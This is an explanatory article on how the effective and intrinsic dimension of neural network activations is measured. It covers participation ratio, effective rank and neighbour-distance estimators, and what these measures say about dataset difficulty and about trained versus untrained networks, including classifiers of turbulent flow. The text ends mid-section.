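# Effective dimension of learned representations: what it says about classification difficulty, and why trained networks can look simpler than random ones

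## What effective dimension means and how it is computed

The effective dimension of a representation is roughly the number of independent directions or coordinates a neural network uses to encode a set of inputs. Researchers compute it in several ways, some based on the spread of the network's activity and others on the distances between nearby points, and the results can differ tenfold on the same data.

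A network that classifies images is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function (often one that replaces negative values with zero) and passes the results on. These results are the layer's activations, one for each unit, or artificial neuron. The first layer works on the pixels, and the last produces a score for each class. The weights start as random numbers (random initialisation), and training gradually adjusts them to reduce the error on labelled examples. An untrained network still has its random starting weights. It also turns every image into activations, but its activations don't depend on the labels.

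When a layer with $n$ units processes an image, its $n$ activations are the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space. A dataset of $N$ images therefore gives a cloud of $N$ points, which is the layer's representation of the data. The cloud usually fills very little of the space. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) estimated that about 19 coordinates would be enough to locate the points in one middle layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, even though the layer has about 100,000 units.

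A drop in a layer's effective dimension after training does not by itself show that the images, or the task of classifying them, are simple. The untrained network received the same images, and only the weights changed. The drop could equally come from the network discarding information not needed to predict the labels, or from a quirk of the estimator.

"Effective dimension" can also describe parameter space, where it means the number of directions the weights need to reach a low training error, or regions of input space. For example, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) measured the dimension of the sets of possible images that a network confidently assigns to one class. Both quantities differ from the dimension of a cloud of activations and need not change with it.

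### Directions that share the variance

The oldest approach looks at how far the cloud extends in each direction. Subtract the average point from every point, so that the cloud sits at the origin, and compute the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{\top}.$$

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the perpendicular axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance along one axis. A cigar-shaped cloud has one large eigenvalue and several small ones, while a round ball has equal eigenvalues. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is the ordinary rank of the matrix, which is of little use in practice because even a tiny variance in a new direction increases it by one.

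The participation ratio is a softer count:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

With four equal eigenvalues of 1, the participation ratio is $4^2/4 = 4$. With eigenvalues 9, 1 and 0, it is $10^2/(81+1) \approx 1.22$, because 90% of the variance lies along the first axis. Adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes the result. As a rule of thumb, if the participation ratio is about $d$, the $d$ largest eigenvalues typically account for 70 to 80% of the variance. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) takes this rule from earlier work in neuroscience.

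Effective rank, in its entropy-based form, starts from the share of the variance on each axis, $p_j = \lambda_j/\sum_k\lambda_k$, and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big).$$

The effective rank is also 4 for four equal eigenvalues. For eigenvalues 9, 1 and 0, the shares are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the entropy is about 0.325, and the effective rank is about 1.38. The participation ratio, $1/\sum_j p_j^2$, is closely related, but it gives large shares more weight because it squares them.

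A cruder alternative is to count how many of the largest eigenvalues are needed to reach some fraction of the total variance, usually 90%. The three measures give similar values on small examples, but they differ when a spectrum has one dominant direction and a long tail, as in the last row here.

| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Components for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
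| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9, 1, 0 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 1 |
| 100, followed by one hundred 1s | 3.96 | 20 | 81 |

If a layer starts with 101 equal eigenvalues and training multiplies the variance along one axis by 100, its participation ratio falls from 101 to about 4. The number of components needed to capture 90% of the variance falls only from 91 to 81. All 101 directions still carry variance, and information has not necessarily been lost. Anyone who reports that training "reduced the dimension" of this layer should therefore say which measure they used.

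The names of these measures can also mislead. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) applies the same ratio to the singular values of the centred data matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are 9, 1 and 0, the singular values are proportional to 3, 1 and 0, so this measure gives 1.6, while the participation ratio is 1.22. The two measures are therefore not comparable, even though their formulas look identical.

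### Coordinates from neighbour distances

All of these measures treat the cloud as if it were flat. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface, or manifold, that contains the cloud. A sheet of paper rolled into a scroll has variance in three directions, but its intrinsic dimension is two because two coordinates locate any spot on the paper.

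*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) sorts the many estimators of dimension into families by the geometric information they use. Work on neural networks mostly uses a family based on distances between neighbours. These estimators rely on the fact that a ball's volume grows as its radius raised to the power of the dimension. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by 4 and the volume of a ten-dimensional ball by 1,024. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume therefore lies close to its surface, so a point's second-nearest neighbour tends to be hardly any farther away than its nearest.

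Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, turned this into an estimator called TwoNN, for "two nearest neighbours". Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and suppose that points fall at random with constant density over this small patch of a $d$-dimensional surface. The ball reaching the first neighbour has volume $v_1 = \omega_d r_1^d$, where $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The shell between the first and second neighbours has volume $v_2 = \omega_d(r_2^d - r_1^d)$. Each is the volume searched before meeting the next point, so, like waiting times between random events, the two volumes are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. Their ratio $v_2/v_1$ exceeds a value $t$ with probability $1/(1+t)$, which does not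 depend on the density of points.

Write $\mu = r_2/r_1$. Then $v_2/v_1 = \mu^d - 1$, and

$$P(\mu > x) = \frac{1}{1+(x^d-1)} = x^{-d}.$$

On a line ($d=1$), the second neighbour is more than 1.5 times as far away as the first in two cases out of three. In ten dimensions this happens less than 2% of the time. Taking logarithms, $\ln\mu$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$, so averaging it over all the points and inverting gives

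$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\mu_i}.$$

For three points with ratios 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, the logarithms are 0.095, 0.182 and 0.405. They add up to 0.683, so the estimated dimension is $3/0.683 \approx 4.4$. A serious estimate needs far more points, but the arithmetic is the same.

Facco and colleagues sort the ratios, plot a transformed version of their cumulative distribution, and take the slope of the best straight line through the origin, rather than using the closed formula. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) gives that formula as an equivalent way to estimate $d$. Facco and colleagues also leave out the 10% of points with the largest ratios. This trimming made no difference for 2,500 points on a rolled-up sheet, where the estimate was 2.01. On a 20-dimensional dataset with extreme outliers, it raised the estimate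 from 6 to 22. Studies can therefore get different estimates just because they treat the largest ratios differently.

The maximum likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel, which papers usually shorten to MLE, is older and uses more neighbours. At a point $x$, with $T_i$ the distance to the $i$-th neighbour, it is

$$\hat{d}(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_i}\right]^{-1}.$$

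Setting $k=2$ leaves a single ratio, which is why *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) describes TwoNN as a special case. The three ratios above give separate estimates of 10.5, 5.5 and 2.5. Levina and Bickel took the plain average of such estimates, which here is 6.1. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) recounts how David MacKay later showed that maximizing the likelihood requires averaging the reciprocals and then inverting the result, which gives 4.4 again.

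Gride, the generalised ratios estimator, reaches farther out in a different manner. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, worked out how the ratio of distances behaves for neighbours of any rank, and the version in common use compares neighbour $2k$ with neighbour $k$: the second with the first, the fourth with the second, the eighth with the fourth. For $\mu_k = r_{2k}/r_k$ the probability density is

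$$p(\mu_k) = \frac{d\,(\mu_k^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\mu_k^{(2k-1)d+1}},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a normalising constant here. At $k=1$ this is TwoNN again. For larger $k$ no neat formula for the best $d$ exists, but a computer finds it in a fraction of a second.

### Why the answer depends on scale

Larger neighbourhoods are useful because real data rarely has the same dimension at every scale. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a rising spiral in three-dimensional space and added a little random noise to every coordinate. The spiral's true dimension is 1, because a single number fixes a position along it, but TwoNN estimated 2.99. The points were so dense that each one's two nearest neighbours lay within the range of the noise, which spreads in all three directions.

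Doimo repeated the exercise with a noisy spiral in the plane, using increasingly large neighbourhoods. The estimated dimension was 2 when the typical distance between neighbours was smaller than the noise, and 1 once that distance was more than about ten times the noise.

More data can therefore make the estimate worse if the goal is to measure the curve rather than the noise. Facco and colleagues had already seen this with 50,000 points on a flat sheet plus slight noise in 20 other directions. Random subsets of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2, and larger subsets gave higher estimates. They advised thinning the dataset progressively, which pushes neighbours apart, and looking for a plateau, a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays roughly constant. Gride keeps all the data and raises $k$ instead. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*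 (2026) uses a $k$ from the range where the estimate levels off in its scale analysis.

Sometimes no plateau appears. For images of the digit 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Doimo's estimates rose from 8 to 13 as the neighbourhoods shrank, and all six estimators he compared showed the rise. Any single figure for the dimension of those images therefore depends on the chosen scale as well as on the data.

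### One curve, two answers

Linear and neighbour-based numbers can disagree even on perfect, noiseless data with unlimited samples. Let $t$ run evenly around a circle from 0 to $2\pi$, and place a point at

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t).$$

The result is a closed loop that bends up and down as it goes round. Each coordinate has variance 1/2 and no two of them correlate, so the covariance matrix has three equal eigenvalues. The participation ratio, the effective rank and the 90% count are therefore all exactly 3. Yet the loop is a one-dimensional curve. Each point has close neighbours only ahead of it and behind it, so TwoNN on a dense sample gives a value near 1. Adding $\sin 2t$, $\cos 3t$ and $\sin 3t$ as coordinates raises the participation ratio to 6, and adding higher harmonics in the same way raises it without limit, even though $t$ remains the only thing that varies.

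The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction, so neither is an upper or lower bound on the other. A flat rectangle three times as long as it is wide has variances in the ratio 9 to 1, so its participation ratio is 1.22, although locating a point on it takes two coordinates. In a similar example from Hadfield, with 1,000 points in the plane, the singular-value measure was 1.514 and TwoNN was 1.942. Hadfield suggests thinking of the first as global and the second as local.

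The gap is large in trained image classifiers. For the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 components to cover 90% of the variance, while TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18. They also built a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, which is flat by construction. TwoNN's estimate for that cloud was two orders of magnitude higher and kept growing with sample size. They conclude that the real points lie on curved surfaces. This is reasonable, but the control does not quite isolate curvature, because a Gaussian cloud also has no clusters. A thousand classes, each on its own small flat patch with its own orientation, would also produce a high linear count and a low local one.

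### Biases that pull the numbers down, or up

The participation ratio comes out too low when the sample is small. There is a hard limit to begin with: after centring, $N$ points can span at most $N-1$ directions, however complicated the layer. But the bias sets in well before that. For a true value $D$, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{D},$$

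which holds when all three quantities are large and no input or unit is much more active than the rest. Here $n$ is the number of units recorded out of a much larger population, the normal situation in neuroscience. With a true value of 50, 200 inputs and 100 units, the formula predicts a measurement of about 29.

Someone studying an artificial network can record every unit, so the middle term drops out. The first term remains, and it reduces large values by a greater proportion than small ones. If two networks have true effective dimensions of 20 and 200 and both are measured on 100 images, the formula gives about 17 and 67, so a tenfold difference appears to be about fourfold.

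The numerator and denominator of the participation ratio are both averages of products over pairs of inputs and pairs of units. In a small sample, an input is often paired with itself, which almost never happens with unlimited inputs. These repeats inflate the denominator and make the ratio too low. Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator averages only over combinations of distinct inputs and distinct units. On synthetic data with a true dimension of 50 and added noise, it recovered the right value over a wide range of sample sizes, with a slight error at the very small end. They also tried it on Llama 3, an open language model with 4,096 units per layer, using a tenth of a set of 483 sentences. The uncorrected estimates were much too low in every layer, although they still showed the general rise and fall from the first layer to the last. Most of the literature on trained and untrained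 networks predates this correction.

Neighbour methods, by contrast, work with modest samples when the dimension is low but fail when it is high. The average ratio $r_2/r_1$ is $d/(d-1)$, which is 2 in two dimensions, 1.11 in ten and 1.02 in fifty. As $d$ grows, the ratio approaches 1, so high dimensions become harder to tell apart, and the number of points needed to cover the surface evenly grows exponentially. Points near a boundary make the estimate worse because they have neighbours on only one side, and in high dimensions most points are near a boundary.

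Ansuini and colleagues consider estimates reliable up to about 20 and say that higher values should be treated as lower bounds. In Doimo's tests on 32,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube, Gride estimated the dimension as 34 using the closest neighbours and 30 using neighbours 16 and 32. In two dimensions, the same procedure gave 1.97 and 1.98.

Schulte and Rügamer argue that, with a bias like this, it isn't even safe to assume that a layer with a higher estimate has a higher true dimension. They prove that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next in ordinary networks, yet the estimates regularly do. In three language models, they found that the Gride estimates closely followed the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues from layer to layer. They suspect that the estimators, which are supposedly local and unaffected by curvature, have in practice been reflecting the spread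 of variance. If so, the two families of measures are less independent than their definitions suggest, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Noise, by contrast, raises neighbour estimates. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN overestimated the dimension of a synthetic curved surface by a wide margin when the activations were noisy. A neighbour estimate can therefore be too low because the dimension is high or too high because the data are noisy, and we can't tell which from the estimate alone.

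### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A trained network and its untrained counterpart can easily give different numbers for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. To rule these out, an experimenter has to keep the following the same on both sides:

- the inputs, including their preprocessing, the mix of classes, and whether they come from the training set or from held-out data
- the layer, and the exact place in it where the activations come from (before or after the nonlinear function, for instance)
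- the number of inputs and, for neighbour estimates, the ranks of the neighbours
- centring, and any rescaling of individual units
- the treatment of pixel positions in convolutional layers.

The mix of classes in a sample affects what a dimension estimate measures. If ten classes form ten tight, well-separated clumps, the participation ratio mostly counts the directions between the clumps, of which there are at most nine. TwoNN mostly measures the variation within a class, because nearly every point has both its nearest neighbours in its own clump. Training that pushes the clumps apart can therefore change the participation ratio a great deal without changing the TwoNN estimate. Ansuini and colleagues report some estimates from 500 images of a single category and others from about 2,000 images of all the categories together, and the two sets measure different things.

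Sample size affects the participation ratio through the bias described above, and it affects neighbour estimates by changing the scale at which they measure dimension. Doimo suggests comparing neighbour estimates at equal values of $N/k$, the number of points divided by the average neighbour rank, because fewer points or higher ranks widen the neighbourhood.

Centring matters because a cloud far from the origin otherwise has one very large, spurious eigenvalue. Take a cloud with ten equal variances of 1, centred at a distance of 10 from the origin along some other axis. Its participation ratio is 10 with centring and 1.21 without, and in untrained networks the offset can be large enough to dominate the result. The usual remedy is to subtract the average point, as above. Subtracting each input's average over the units is a different operation, and Chun and colleagues warn that the two generally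 give different dimensions. Subtracting the average point doesn't affect TwoNN, because shifting the whole cloud leaves the distances between neighbours unchanged. Rescaling each unit to the same variance can change both the spectrum and the distances.

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in the image, so its output is a grid. At the end of ResNet-152, a deep image classifier that Doimo examined, each image yields 100,352 activations, from 2,048 filters at each of 49 positions. One can join these into one long vector, or average over the positions and keep 2,048 numbers, which discards where in the picture a feature occurred. A third option is to treat every position as a separate point. That multiplies the sample by 49, but many of the new points are adjacent patches of the same photograph, so a neighbour estimate may reflect how smoothly one picture varies more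 than how the pictures differ.

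## Ranking image datasets by difficulty with a trained ResNet

*Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (Janik and Witaszczyk, 2020) proposed using the effective dimension of a trained network's activations as a signature of the task it has learned. Janik and Witaszczyk trained the same image classifier on several datasets and computed two numbers for its layers, an effective dimension and an entropy that describes how the units switch on and off. They suggest that these properties of the network also reveal structure in the dataset. The effective dimension ranked four familiar datasets in the order most people would expect. But with random labels, networks trained on the same task ended up at opposite ends of the scale depending on whether they memorised the labels, which makes it hard to treat the effective dimension as a property of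 the task alone.

### Counting independent channels

For $N$ images, a convolutional layer produces an array of size $N \times H \times W \times C$, where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid of positions and $C$ is the number of channels, each the output of one filter. Janik and Witaszczyk treat every position in every image as a separate sample, so the array becomes a table with one column per channel and one row for each position in each image. They compute the table's entropy-based effective rank, $D = \exp(-\sum_i r_i \ln r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th of $C$ axes. They call this "effective dimension", but "channel effective rank" is less ambiguous when other measures are also discussed.

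The rearrangement lets the measure count features. Whittaker, Janik and Oz (2023), who later used the measure on images of fluids in *Neural Network Complexity of Chaos and Turbulence*, explain that they are interested in whether the channels, treated as individual features, are independent of one another. A filter that responds to vertical edges counts as one feature wherever those edges appear in the picture.

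Suppose a layer has a single channel on a 32 × 32 grid, and in each image its filter responds at exactly one position, chosen at random. If we join the 1,024 activations into one vector per image, the covariance matrix has 1,023 equal nonzero eigenvalues, so the effective rank is 1,023. If we average over the positions instead, every image gives the same number and there is no variance. If we treat each position as a separate sample, the effective rank is 1. In *Spectral Analysis of Latent Representations*, Shenk, Richter and colleagues (2019) compute an earlier measure, called saturation, by averaging each channel over the image, counting the components needed to reach 99% of the variance, and dividing that count by the number of channels.

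Treating positions as samples also increases the sample size. On a 32 × 32 grid, 10,000 images supply about 10 million rows, so the small-sample bias nearly disappears for a layer with a few dozen channels, although neighbouring positions are far from independent. But it also limits $D$ to at most $C$, however varied the images are. In practice $D$ is often well below $C$. For example, if one axis out of 64 carries half the variance and the other 63 share the rest equally, $D$ is about 15.9.

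The covariance also mixes differences between images with differences between positions within the same image. A dataset of 10,000 copies of one richly textured photograph could therefore have a high channel effective rank, even though there would be no differences between images for a classifier to learn.

### The entropy of on and off

The nonlinear function in these networks is ReLU, which changes only negative values, setting them to zero. A unit whose input is positive for every image is therefore doing purely linear work, and a unit that is always off contributes nothing. Only units that switch between the two states make the computation nonlinear. Janik and Witaszczyk's other measure, which they call complexity, records each unit's state as 1 or 0 and takes the entropy of the patterns. In bits, this is

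$$S = -\sum_{z} p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

where $z$ is a pattern of states across the units and $p(z)$ is how often it occurs. If no unit ever switches, $S = 0$. Two units that are each on half the time give 2 bits if they switch independently and 1 bit if they always switch together.

The entropy doesn't depend on the size of the activations, so a unit that alternates between zero and a tiny positive value can add a full bit to it while barely changing the channel effective rank. Conversely, sixteen uncorrelated channels with equal variance have a channel effective rank of 16 whether or not any unit ever switches off. The channel effective rank also doesn't capture nonlinear dependence. Like the participation ratio, it would be 3 for the closed loop with three uncorrelated coordinates, even though only one thing varies. Neither measure uses the labels, so a layer can score high on both while containing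 little information that helps with classification.

The entropy is also much harder to estimate. Sixteen units have 65,536 possible patterns, and 64 units have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. On an 8 × 8 grid, 10,000 images give 640,000 samples, so an estimate from pattern counts can't exceed $\log_2 640{,}000 \approx 19.3$ bits, though the true entropy for 64 units could be as high as 64 bits. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) describes the same problem for a related quantity, the information that on/off patterns carry about the labels. When nearly every sample has its own pattern, the count-based estimate approaches the full entropy of the labels whether or not the network has learned anything about the classes, and the standard bias corrections don't fix this. Whittaker and colleagues say that Janik and Witaszczyk's entropy can be calculated but takes a lot of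 computation, and they use only the effective dimension.

### Four datasets in the expected order

Janik and Witaszczyk used ResNet-56, a classifier designed for 32 × 32 images. It has 27 residual blocks, each of which passes its input through two convolutional layers and adds the result to the input. The blocks form three stages with 16, 32 and 64 channels, on grids of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 respectively.

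They trained this network in the same way on MNIST, KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters from old books), FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They used coloured versions of the first three, which are originally greyscale, and this removes one trivial reason for CIFAR-10 to score higher. All four datasets have ten classes, which matters because the number of classes can by itself affect the dimension of the last layers.

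The effective dimension, averaged over the top block of the network, increased in the order MNIST, KMNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10. Whittaker and colleagues report the same order for the sum over all layers. In every dataset, the value grew with depth and fell only just before the final classification layer. Whittaker and colleagues take the growth to mean that the task needs features spread over larger and larger parts of the image. Telling a car from a truck, for example, requires combining features such as wheels and a metallic finish. They attribute the fall to the network merging this information into the few features it needs to choose among ten classes.

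Some of the growth may occur because the number of channels, which caps the effective rank, rises from 16 to 64 through the network. If the effective rank goes from 8 in a 16-channel layer to 16 in a 64-channel layer, the dimension doubles but the fraction of channels used halves. Shenk and colleagues measured this fraction, called saturation, and found a very different profile in a VGG-type network trained on CIFAR-10. Saturation was high in the early layers, rose briefly, and then declined to a fairly stable low level. More channels don't necessarily raise the effective rank, though, since in some of Whittaker and colleagues' fluid tasks it falls with depth while the number of channels grows.

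Janik and Witaszczyk also trained the network on images that they had cut into tiles and shuffled. This preserves the content of each tile but breaks up larger structure, which is relevant to their idea that successive layers expose structure at successively larger scales. How much harder shuffling makes the images to classify depends on the classifier. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019), a fixed shuffle of the individual pixels of FashionMNIST lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 94.3% to 89.6%. The accuracy of a fully connected network, whose architecture ignores which pixels are adjacent, fell only from 91.0% to 90.9%. The shuffle destroys no information, since anyone who knows it can undo it, but it makes the images less suited to convolutional filters. A ResNet's effective dimension on shuffled images therefore partly reflects the ResNet's architecture.

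### Same task, opposite extremes

Janik and Witaszczyk trained the network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. Effective dimension was at the high extreme in the runs that succeeded and at the low extreme in those that never learned most of the labels.

The high values make sense because random labels can put two very similar ships in different classes, so the network needs features that separate individual pictures. With the true labels, it can ignore most of what distinguishes one ship from another. Random labels also have no pattern to learn. For 50,000 images and ten classes, they contain $50{,}000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 166{,}000$ bits, and a network that gets 99% of them right has to store nearly all of that.

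In the failed runs, training probably never built such features. Similar images with contradictory labels push the weights in opposite directions, and early in training these pushes largely cancel. A network that stays in this state responds to most images in much the same way, so it needs few independent channels.

Effective dimension seems to track how many features the network built rather than how hard the task was. Both groups of networks faced an equally hard task, by any ordinary standard the hardest in the study because there was no rule to find, yet the failed runs scored lower than the successful ones. A low value can therefore mean that the task needed few features or that the network failed to learn the ones it needed, and we can't tell which without the accuracy.

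Comparing the random-label runs with the ordinary ones is less reliable. Janik and Witaszczyk trained the random-label networks without weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and measured them on the training images. Either choice could shift the effective dimension. Whittaker and colleagues later added a little weight decay to reduce the variance of their effective dimensions, so they evidently expected it to matter. Comparing the random-label runs that succeeded with those that failed avoids this problem, since none of them used weight decay.

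### From random weights to trained ones

When a ResNet-56 was trained with ordinary labels, its effective dimension and on/off entropy both rose. Janik and Witaszczyk plot these values but don't tabulate them, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

They also followed the total correlation of the units,

$$T = \sum_i S(z_i) - S(z),$$

which is the amount by which the entropies of the separate units exceed the entropy of the joint pattern. In the two-unit example above, $T$ is 0 for units that switch independently and 1 bit for units that always switch together. They report power-law scaling during training, which appears as a straight line when both axes of the graph are logarithmic.

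Richter, Malihi and colleagues (2021) saw a similar rise in saturation in *Exploring the Properties and Evolution of Neural Network Eigenspaces during Training*. In small fully connected networks, saturation started low, rose each epoch at about the pace at which the loss settled, and then flattened out, even when the network went on to overfit. Saturation converged similarly in convolutional networks, but Shenk and colleagues noticed that networks with too few filters for their task tended to start with high saturation.

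*On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) describes activation entropy as falling during training. This result and the rise in on/off entropy can both be right, because the two entropies measure different things. The paper sorts each unit's activation values into bins, computes an entropy for each unit separately, and adds up the results. The total depends on the sizes of the activations, which the on/off entropy ignores, and it counts units that behave identically as if each added new information.

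Training can also lower the channel effective rank. Whittaker and colleagues applied the same estimator to a ResNet-18 with fluid images as input, and found much higher values with random weights than after training.

### Does the order measure difficulty?

Whittaker and colleagues call the ranking of the four datasets a "qualitative validation" of effective dimension as a measure of task complexity, because it matches the tasks' "intuitive complexity". Four items can be arranged in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match that order about 4% of the time. The match would be modest evidence for the measure if nothing else produced the same order, but the images also differ in visual detail. A digit on a plain background has less detail than a photograph, whatever the labels are, so a measure that responded only to visual detail might well produce the same ranking.

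Outside evidence supports part of the order, that KMNIST is harder than MNIST. *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2018), which introduced KMNIST, reports that the same 18-layer ResNet, trained on each dataset, got 0.44% of MNIST and 2.18% of KMNIST wrong. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which learns no features, also did worse on KMNIST, with 8.44% wrong against 2.86% on MNIST.

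Clanuwat and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that difficulty is a single quantity. KMNIST is hard because one character may have several quite different, readable written forms, while FashionMNIST is hard partly because shirts and coats look alike at 28 × 28 pixels. People classify only 83.5% of FashionMNIST images correctly. A network plausibly needs more features to handle many written forms, but more features won't help it classify a truly ambiguous image. Effective dimension could therefore respond strongly to the variety in KMNIST and hardly at all to the ambiguity in FashionMNIST, although both raise the error rate.

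Richter and colleagues come closest to an independent replication. They trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, all resized to 224 × 224 pixels, and saturation increased in that order. They concede that task complexity is hard to define precisely, and rank the datasets by number of classes and visual complexity. The number of classes also grows across the datasets, from 10 to 200 to 1,000, so it could explain the increase. Shenk and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness, because CIFAR-10 gave higher saturation than its cats and dogs alone but also has five times as many classes. They had picked cats and dogs because classifiers confuse that pair most often, so saturation may depend more on the number of classes than on how hard they are to tell apart.

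The architecture matters too. Richter and colleagues trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10, reducing the number of filters from the usual count to one sixteenth of it, and average saturation rose as the networks shrank. Part of the rise is arithmetic, because saturation is measured as a fraction of the layer's width. But *A Theoretical-Empirical Approach to Estimating Sample Complexity of DNNs* (2021) found an effect in the same direction with a measure that doesn't divide by width. It defines effective dimension as the smallest bottleneck width beyond which widening stops helping. On MNIST this was 3 for a small convolutional network with two filters in its first layer and 2 for networks with four or six. Janik and Witaszczyk's ranking comes from one architecture, so it doesn't show whether another would rank the datasets the same way.

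A convincing confirmation would start with a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the trained network's own activations. The number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy would work, and so might the class-separability score that *Efficient Image Dataset Classification Difficulty Estimation for Predicting Deep-Learning Accuracy* (2018) uses to estimate difficulty. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) has a useful design that compares easy and hard pairs of classes from the same dataset. In MNIST, the easy pair is 0 and 7 and the hard pair is 7 and 9, chosen by how similar the images look. Its definition of task complexity wouldn't work as the independent measure, because it is based on how the trained network responds to probes.

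Pairs like these have the same number of classes but different images. A stricter test would also keep the images the same and vary only how the classes are grouped. For example, one network could separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles, while another separates two mixed groups of five classes. If both networks fit their labels equally well and the harder grouping still gave the higher effective dimension across several architectures, the difference would have to come from the labelling rule.

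## Telling turbulence from chaos, noise and photographs

Whittaker and colleagues applied the channel effective rank, previously used on images of digits and clothing, to fluid flows. Chaos and turbulence are both complex, but neither has a precisely defined measure of complexity. The researchers therefore treated complexity in relative terms, by asking how elaborate a computation a neural network needs to tell turbulent flow from something else. Their classifiers relied on a fairly simple statistic of the images. The effective dimension here describes the distinction the network had to make, which is much simpler than turbulence itself.

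### Two kinds of irregular flow

In a chaotic flow, a tiny change at the start soon leads to a completely different pattern. A turbulent flow is unpredictable in the same way, but it also has eddies of many sizes, and energy passes between them with regular statistics. The Reynolds number indicates whether to expect chaos or turbulence. It is $Re = lv/\nu$, where $l$ is a typical length, $v$ is the difference in velocity over that length, and $\nu$ is the viscosity. *The Universal Statistical Structure and Scaling Laws of Chaos and Turbulence* (Levi and Oz, 2023) puts chaotic flow at Reynolds numbers of about 10 to 100 and fully developed turbulence at 1,000 or more.

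The simulated fluids are two-dimensional, and a random force stirs them at one chosen scale. In two dimensions, energy moves from the stirring scale to larger and larger eddies, a process called the inverse cascade. Its signature is the energy spectrum $E(k)$, which gives the energy at each wavenumber $k$. A high wavenumber means small features. In the inverse cascade,

$$E(k) \propto k^{-5/3},$$

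so doubling the wavenumber cuts the energy to about 31%.

Levi and Oz reused the simulations from the classification study. They describe the chaotic images as snapshots taken before turbulent scaling appears. Each image is a 435 × 435 map of vorticity, the local rate of rotation, with opposite signs for clockwise and anticlockwise motion. Some of the fluids are incompressible, and others are weakly compressible, meaning their density varies slightly.

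### Tasks that accuracy couldn't rank

In each task, one class was turbulent flow and the other was chaotic flow, some form of artificial noise, or photographs of cats or dogs. A ResNet-18 reached 99 to 100% accuracy on almost all of these tasks within one epoch, a single pass through the training images. Accuracy therefore couldn't be used to tell which task was harder.

Whittaker and colleagues instead measured the channel effective rank of the network's internal activations at four stages, which have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. In some of the fluid tasks, the effective rank fell with depth, even though its upper limit, the number of channels, rose eightfold.

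The trained values could be very small. Whittaker and colleagues obtained an effective dimension of about 1.6 for a trained classifier, the value for two directions that split the variance 82 to 18. A two-class task needs no more than this at the end of the network, because a single number is enough to choose between two labels. A low value at an earlier stage is more informative, because the network still has several layers left to combine features.

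The values for fluid images were much higher with random weights than with trained ones. This is plausibly because random filters respond to many kinds of variation without favouring any, while training strengthens the few responses that separate the two classes. The other responses need not disappear, since amplifying one direction lowers the effective rank even if the rest keep their variance.

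Comparing tasks is harder, because they differ in their images as well as in the distinction the network has to learn. Photographs of animals contain fur, faces and backgrounds, which could raise the effective rank of a mixed set even if the network needed only one crude clue to separate them from vorticity maps. Passing the same turbulent images through every trained network would test this, because any remaining difference in effective rank would come from what the networks had learned.

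### The spectrum as the clue

To find out what the networks were using, Whittaker and colleagues constructed adversarial examples, which are images altered until a classifier gives the wrong answer. What changes in such an image is a guide to what the classifier responds to. They identified the feature as the spectrum of the two-point correlation of the vorticity,

$$C(r) = \langle \omega(x)\,\omega(x+r)\rangle,$$

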